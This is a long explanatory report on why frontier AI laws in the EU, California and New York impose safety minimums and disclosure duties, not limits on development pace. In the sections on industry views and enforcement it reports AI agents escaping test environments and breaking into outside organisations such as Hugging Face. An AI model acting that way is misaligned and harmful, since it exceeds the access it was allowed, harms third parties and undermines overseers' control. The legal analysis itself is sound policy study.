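# Why enacted frontier AI laws set safety minimums and disclosure duties instead of limits on pace

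## What a frontier AI law can limit

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted the first one in 2024 as part of its AI Act, California enacted one in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since followed. These laws require developers to take precautions against catastrophic accidents and misuse, or to disclose the precautions they take. None limits how capable a model may become or how soon a company may replace it with a better one.

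Some people in the AI industry are sympathetic to limiting the pace of development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Also in July, staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

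### Training compute and the legal lines

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. *Data on AI Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as models grow. Companies need a firmer definition to know whether a statute covers them, and California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

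That count of operations is the model's training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has covered and a chip's speed to the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 10,000 of them running for a year to reach 10^26. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that a 10^25 run would cost about $10 million and a 10^26 run about $104 million, including an extra 50% for bugs and failed attempts.

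Frontier AI laws count the operations used to train a model mostly because a regulator has to know whom the law covers before a dangerous model exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler list all these advantages and add that training compute tracks capability, without which the others would be of little use. The "scaling laws" of machine learning describe how a model's prediction error falls as compute rises, although particular abilities arrive less predictably. Direct tests of a model's abilities would measure risk better, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an "initial filter" and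 argue that it should not by itself settle which safeguards a developer must adopt.

One such filter is the *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put the first one in force, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model had reached that level at the time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first crossing to February 2025, by Grok-3 from Elon Musk's xAI. President Trump revoked the order, but legislators in California and New York had taken up the number. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which covered models already on the market. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities",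 which place it in the legal category of systemic risk. *Recital 111* calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months, so models below the threshold become more capable each year. Growing budgets also push more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that instead covered all models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 a year. To keep its definitions current, California's SB 53 requires the state's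 Department of Technology to review them each year and recommend whether to change them, with a preference for definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

### Four kinds of rule and one training run

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The compute would cost a little over $310 million at Clark's 2024 prices. The run would be smaller than Grok-3's, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, but well above both legal thresholds. How the law affects the developer depends on which of four kinds of rule the legislature has written.

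The mildest kind of limit is a *disclosure duty*, which requires a developer to publish or report something. SB 53 consists largely of these duties. The developer must publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. It must report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, but this can come out on the same day as the model, so the duty need not delay the release.

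Beyond disclosure, SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own safety framework. But the developer writes that framework and can revise it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that commits to little has little to comply with. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) prefers New York's 2025 approach, in which the legislature wrote protections into the law itself. The argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators know too little to choose the right protections. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones may arrive after the harm, and it presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence first.

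A *safety minimum*, or floor, is a standard of care or protection that a developer must meet however fast it works. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, contained several. Before starting the training run, the developer in the example would have needed cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety protocol. It would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A developer that was not ready on the planned date would have had to postpone the run, but once ready it could have trained with 3 × 10^26 operations or with 3 × 10^27.

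The strictest safety minimum is a *conditional release ban*, which forbids releasing a model while it poses an unreasonable risk of grave harm. The main example is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE bill, as the legislature passed it that June. It prohibited a large developer from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting largely unsupervised in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban among the main differences between the New York bill and SB 53.

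For the developer in the example, the ban changes nothing during training. But if tests on the finished model show that it gives a novice usable help with a pathogen, and that users can easily get around its refusals, the developer cannot release it until the remaining risk is reasonable. In the meantime, the developer can retrain the model, add filters and test again. SB 1047 had a similar clause. Both bills also covered the developer's own use of the model, with exceptions for work such as training and testing it, so a company could not avoid the ban by using a dangerous model only internally.

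A *pace limit* is a rule meant to slow or cap the growth of capability itself. It can take three forms.

- A *compute cap* sets a legal maximum on the computation a developer may use. With a cap of 10^26, the planned run becomes illegal a third of the way through, and no safeguard makes it lawful.
- A *capability threshold* sets a level of measured ability that a model may not pass until specified safeguards are in place. The developer could begin its run but would have to stop if the model reached, say, a set score on tests of autonomous research.
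- A *waiting period* imposes a delay at some step. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies should use a model for AI research only some nine months after its training ends. The developer could sell its new model at once while its own researchers made do with an older one.

The waiting period would have had little effect a few years ago. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A company that works this way would build its next model more slowly if it couldn't use its newest one.

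### Thresholds and caps

In SB 53, 10^26 operations is the threshold at which a developer's duties begin. The developer can continue a training run past that point, whereas under a cap, passing it would be an offence. Readers can easily mistake the figure for a limit because it appears in so many laws and proposals.

A compute cap also depends far more on enforcement than a compute threshold does. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that developers report their training compute accurately or report every run. A developer that understates its compute to stay under a threshold avoids some paperwork and some duties of care, while one that does so to evade a cap gains a model that its law-abiding competitors may not build. Because the incentive to cheat is so much stronger under a cap, a legislature could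 accept self-reported figures for a threshold but hardly for a cap.

A cap on training compute would not freeze capability. If better algorithms keep having the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a developer limited to 10^26 operations would need about 14 months to match a model trained today with 3 × 10^26. To hold capability constant, a legislature would have to keep lowering the cap.

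### Where the line blurs

A conditional release ban can slow a developer considerably. If the developer needs eight months to make its model safe enough, the ban delays release by eight months, and if nobody knows how to make such a model safe, the ban has no end date. To the developer, this may feel much like a pace limit. But a developer that meets the safety standard quickly can then move as fast as it likes, whereas a compute cap or waiting period would still hold it back along with everyone else.

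Capability thresholds fit this test less neatly, because they too stop applying once the safeguards are in place. They belong with pace limits because they halt development before anyone has proposed a release, and because a model's capabilities alone trigger them, whether or not that model has proved dangerous. Some proposals cannot be classified clearly as either. Lifland and colleagues count among their pacing measures a maximum level of risk, for instance less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. This is written as a safety minimum, but outside assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody can yet measure well, and how cautious they were would determine how fast the companies moved.

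### Three explanations and their tests

There are three common explanations for why enacted frontier AI laws do not limit the pace of development. The first is that AI companies, which stood to lose most from delay, lobbied legislators and persuaded them to weaken or drop the stricter rules. The second is that legislators kept to what they had the power to enact and what would survive court challenges and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). The third is that legislators feared that developers held back at home would lose to rivals elsewhere. Axios describes the labs themselves as caught in a similar prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept a slower pace but none wants to slow down alone.

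Each bill's drafting history can help test the lobbying explanation. SB 1047 drew a "massive amount of media and lobbying attention", according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, but that doesn't show that lobbying changed the bill. If lobbyists got pace limits removed, the limits should appear in early drafts and be missing from later ones. If the first draft had none, that would weaken the lobbying explanation but not rule it out, since a sponsor may leave out whatever looks certain to lose. Release bans need the same check separately, because lobbying might well explain weaker safety minimums and have nothing to do with the absence of pace limits.

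If doubts about their legal powers kept California and New York from limiting the pace of AI development, the EU should have gone further than they did. Federal law can preempt state law, and MultiState suggested in 2025 that matching statutes in the two states might better withstand preemption. The EU legislates for its whole single market and has no federal government above it. If EU law goes only about as far as the states' laws, legal doubts don't fully explain why the states stopped where they did.

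The evidence that competitiveness was a motive lies in whether lawmakers' findings, debates and veto messages name China, other American states or anyone else who might pull ahead. The legislative texts contain little such evidence. SB 1047 and SB 53 both open by declaring that California is "leading the world" in AI, and neither set of findings names a rival. That line could reflect fear of losing the lead or ordinary legislative pride. Even an explicit warning about China needs careful interpretation, because it may have come from companies lobbying against the bill. Who raised the argument first, and whether the text changed afterwards, matters more than how often it came up.

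## The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of use, and places extra duties on developers of a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Those extra duties are the EU's frontier AI law. Developers have had to comply with them since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. They apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so they matter most to the large American developers.

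### Classification and notification

The Act defines "high impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must weigh, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 EU businesses have registered to use it.

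Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The Commission can use this power to change which models the duties cover, but not to turn the threshold into a compute cap.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer from the earlier example, which plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, would pass the EU threshold about a thirtieth of the way through. It would know this long before, because it would have to reserve the chips in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should therefore estimate their compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission based on that estimate.

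When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. The Commission also publishes a list of the classified models. Notification is a disclosure duty with no waiting period, so the developer can start training without a reply.

### The four duties of Article 55

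Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds four duties:

- The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
- It must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks to the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development.
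- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Incident reporting is a disclosure duty, and the others are safety minimums. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, so it does not explicitly ban the release of a model above a given level of risk. A developer also does not need a licence or an outside certificate before it releases a model. Until the EU publishes a technical standard, a developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. A developer that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

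### What the Commission can order

The AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents from a developer under Article 91. If those are not enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, provided only that the request is "necessary and appropriate". Before any of these steps, the two sides may hold a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make commitments that the developer offers there legally binding.

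Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93, breaches its duties, gives misleading information or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in revenue could therefore face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. For a company with revenue around $500 million, the maximum would be roughly €15 million, about a twentieth of what the training run in the example costs. Such a company would probably worry more about losing access to the EU market.

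These powers cover the sale and use of a model in the EU. They do not extend to ordering a developer to stop training.

### The research exemption

The limit on the Commission's powers follows from the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the text). Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to Recital 25, the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

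Capping training would therefore require changing the Act's scope as well as setting a limit, because a cap would have to apply during training, which is development. The EU could cap training indirectly by keeping models off its market if they were trained with more than a set amount of compute. That would fit better with a law about products, but it would need a new prohibition, since Article 51 uses compute only to assign duties. A developer could still train such a model outside the EU and sell it in other markets.

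The exemption is in some tension with the duty in Article 55 to deal with risks from development. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". One way to reconcile the two is to read the Act as requiring a developer that eventually sells a model in the EU to be able to show that it managed the risks throughout, including during training. A developer that never brings its model to the EU would then have none of these duties for the same training run.

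The Act is less clear about a company that uses a finished model internally before selling it, or instead of selling it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that internal use can bring a model within the Act, because "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's "own use in the Union". Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering only work done before any deployment, internal or external. But the argument applies only to use in the EU, and the definition of putting into service refers to AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could invoke this exclusion for a model it uses only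 for AI research, but hardly for one it also sells.

The Act contains no waiting period like the one Lifland and colleagues propose, and it may not even apply to a company's use of its own models for AI research.

### How the duties came about

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, and a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants has no single purpose. In December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, proposed extending the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. The Commission would work out later how they would apply.

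OpenAI had already objected to treating general-purpose AI as high-risk. It told EU officials in a September 2022 paper, which *Time* published the following June, that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". *Time* noted that Parliament's text left out earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI and other companies had asked for this change.

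By then ChatGPT, released in late November 2022, had changed the debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied in April. They shared the concern about how fast AI was advancing, called for an international summit and promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI. They did not adopt the pause and chose to write safety duties instead.

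The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 covered every "foundation model", its term for broadly capable models, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to test the model, involve independent experts where appropriate and enter the model in an EU database. A developer could still have released a model with risks it could not remove, as long as it documented them, so even this version was milder than a conditional release ban.

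OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in May that the company would try to comply and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The strongest opposition that autumn came from Europe. Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed lighter duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models of any size, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over their position, as Euractiv reported.

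In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in AI itself, and they did not want the EU to impose untested rules on the technology.

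Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, made much the same case. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act had started as a product safety law and should go back to regulating applications. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral and held shares in it. Germany's Aleph Alpha also lobbied against rules for models. The companies' position was close enough to their governments' to suggest influence, but both governments also had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry, so the similarity alone does not show who persuaded whom.

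Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Providers of all general-purpose models got documentation and copyright duties, and providers of models with systemic risk also got the duties of Article 55. Parliament won binding law with fines. France, Germany and Italy won a narrower scope and a role for codes, which providers could use to show compliance but which did not replace the law. The 10^25 threshold also left out every model that Mistral had released by then. Parliament's requirement to reduce risks had applied to all foundation models, so the compromise was weaker for most of them, but for the largest it added a duty to report serious incidents.

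The deal did not satisfy the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Days later, he warned that the EU risked regulating things it would no longer invent, and he pointed out that Britain, France's close competitor in AI, would have no such rules for foundation models. We would expect this sort of explicit reference to a rival if the competitiveness explanation were right. But he was objecting to documentation and safety duties, since no pace limit was under consideration.

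The main official drafts from 2021 to 2024 also contained no compute cap, capability threshold or waiting period, so lobbyists cannot have had one removed. The companies and governments instead contested whether model developers should have any binding safety duties, and the opposition visibly narrowed the law.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is brief, and the Code of Practice describes how to comply with it. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

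The safety chapter requires a safety framework and lists four risks that a developer must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before placing a model on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report on its risk assessment and safeguards. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first report: two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

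Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, comes closest to limiting pace. Signatories may continue developing a model, offer it on the market or use it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must reduce them before proceeding. It can add safeguards, withhold or restrict the release, or recall the model, and must then reassess the risks.

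This resembles the conditional release ban in New York's 2025 bill in its effect on release, but it also applies to development. Suppose tests halfway through training show that the model in the example can plan and carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, and that the developer's security is too weak to keep thieves from copying the model. A signatory would have to pause training until its security was good enough.

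However, the outcome depends on what risk counts as acceptable, and the developer decides that for itself. Measure 4.1 requires it to define risk tiers in advance, based on measurable capabilities, and to justify where it sets the limit. This limit is something like a capability threshold. The AI Office can question a lenient one, and a developer that cannot defend it may have trouble showing that it complies with Article 55. But the Code sets no common maximum, so if two companies found the same capability in their models, one could stop while the other continued.

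Signing the Code is voluntary. About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and deployment of AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission's list of signatories did not include the large Chinese developers. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and prove its compliance in some other way.

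xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rest, which suggests that the rule on unacceptable risk was not its main obstacle. The leading developers already had safety frameworks with capability levels at which they promised stronger safeguards, so the Code's terms were close to their existing policies. This probably made the rule easier to accept, but it also means the rule may change their behaviour less than its wording implies.

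### The digital omnibus

Leaders of European companies, including Mensch and the heads of Airbus and other large firms, signed an open letter in July 2025 asking the Commission to suspend the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. The EU granted part of the request in July 2026, when lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the regulation postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

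The frontier duties hardly changed. The independent site euaiact.com lists Article 55 as unchanged since its adoption, and the Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Articles 51 or 93. The procedure for codes changed slightly. Originally, the AI Office and a board of national representatives together judged whether a code covered the legal duties. Now the Commission decides and need only take "utmost account" of the board's opinion, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. Industry thus won a delay for rules that affected many European manufacturers, but not for the duties on the largest models.

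### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began enforcement with a small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The Commission had spent the previous year in technical discussions with developers, which its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion fails.

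The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

By then several models had escaped their test environments. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Soares also found that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI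 failed to report an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

The escapes turned the research exemption into a practical dispute. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In the same report, an unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

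The official's reading is sensible as policy but has little support in the text. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an unplanned break-in does not fit well. Scannell called it a stretch to say that a developer had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. If a court agreed with him, the Commission would have to wait until a developer marketed the model, or rely on other laws. Even if the court sided with the Commission, the Act would apply because of the escape and its effects, so a training run that stayed inside the laboratory would remain exempt.

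In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. As of early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules.

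In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that companies should slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss it. But Soares reports that when reporters asked whether the EU needed new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson said it already had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wanted stronger enforcement and clearer rules against irresponsible companies rather than a ban on research.

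## California's vetoed SB 1047

Unlike the EU's AI Act, California's SB 1047 would have regulated the training run itself. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No version of the bill capped training compute or capability. The first version forbade some training runs, but amendments had removed that rule by the summer, before public debate over the bill peaked.

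### Which models it covered

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Under this second test, a developer that used better algorithms to reach the same performance with a third of the compute would still have had to comply. But the test would also have covered more models every year, including some from small firms.

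By June legislators had dropped the performance test and added a cost test. The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

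If Clark's cost estimate had not allowed for bugs and failed attempts, a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. No existing model had been trained with that many operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. As chips became cheaper, some powerful models would have cost less than that to train and fallen outside the law, and the agency could not have brought them back under it.

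### Duties before training

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision in ways that would be crimes if a human did the same. The definition covered other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

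Before training began, the bill required the developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. The developer also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and any modified copies the developer controlled. When deciding whether to shut down, the developer had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

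The shutdown requirement alarmed people who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that August that a kill switch would devastate the open-source community. The Assembly committee had said in June that developers would need to shut down only models they controlled. However, the bill's text of 3 July stated that limit for modified copies but not for the original model. Li therefore had reason to worry about the wording, even if the committee was right about the intention. The August amendments extended the limit to the original model.

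The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, an early version of SB 53's safety framework. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its testing procedure and when the developer would order a shutdown. The testing procedure had to address whether someone could use the model to create another covered model in a way that might lead to critical harm. This provision was an early attempt to legislate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, but it required only testing and imposed no waiting period.

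The bill would have let developers choose the details of their protocols, but a weak protocol would not have protected them. The bill separately required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks, and a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies building similarly powerful models.

### The ban on training and the ban on release

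The February version also required a developer to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This was the closest SB 1047 came to a pace limit.

A developer could avoid the rule by making a "positive safety determination", certifying that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. It could do this before training if, for instance, the new model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than an existing model that clearly lacked such capabilities. A company building the most capable model yet could hardly do this, so it would have had to judge, without knowing what the model could do, whether its security and planned safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable.

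A strict reading of SB 1047's training rule might have stopped frontier training until developers could predict their models' abilities much better. A lenient reading might have stopped very little, because developers would have made the first judgement without needing state approval. Under either reading, the rule was a safety minimum because it depended on risk rather than on a fixed amount of compute or level of capability, though it would have applied earlier than a conditional release ban does.

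The legislature weakened this part of the bill in stages. In April it turned the safety determination into an optional "limited duty exemption", which the Assembly committee removed in June. The ban on starting a run does not appear in the committee's June summary of the duties before training or in the July text. The remaining duty was to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks. The committee did not list the ban's removal among its main amendments, so it is hard to attribute the change to a particular opponent. But the first draft did contain something like a pace limit, so the lobbying explanation cannot be dismissed on the grounds that there was never one to remove.

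The final text kept the conditional release ban, which prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public or to customers if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The ban also covered most internal use, so a company could not have used a model to design its successor if it considered that model too dangerous to sell.

SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk could have slowed AI research, but only while the risk stayed unreasonable. The ban would have come closest to limiting capability for open-weight models, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, the developer might never have been able to publish it openly, although it could still have offered access through its own servers. Opponents were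 right that the bill favoured closed models among the most capable models. Supporters could answer that a closed model is easier to correct after someone finds a problem.

### Audits, cloud companies and penalties

From January 2026, the bill would have required a developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer would also have had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about safety incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of its controls. The bill would have barred retaliation against employees who warned the authorities about such risks.

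The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and payment method and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's computing resources. These records could have helped the state find a developer that hid a training run. A compute cap would need similar monitoring, but SB 1047 used the monitoring to identify developers with duties under the bill and did not require operators to refuse large jobs.

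If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. At Clark's prices, the maximum penalties for the earlier example of a 3 × 10^26-operation run would be about $31 million and $94 million. The first figure is roughly double the maximum EU fine for a company with $500 million in revenue. But the EU can fine a developer that breaks its duties without causing harm, which California mostly could not have done under the bill as amended in August 2024.

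### What changed in August

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August, which the table compares with the text of 3 July.

| Provision | 3 July 2024 | Version sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|
| State regulator | New Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board | No Division; an existing agency writes rules for a nine-member board to approve |
| Penalties for breaching safety duties | For any violation from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
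| Court orders | Shutdown or deletion of a model, after harm or an imminent threat | Injunctions in general; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the attorney general |
| Release ban | Commercial or public use | Also most internal use |
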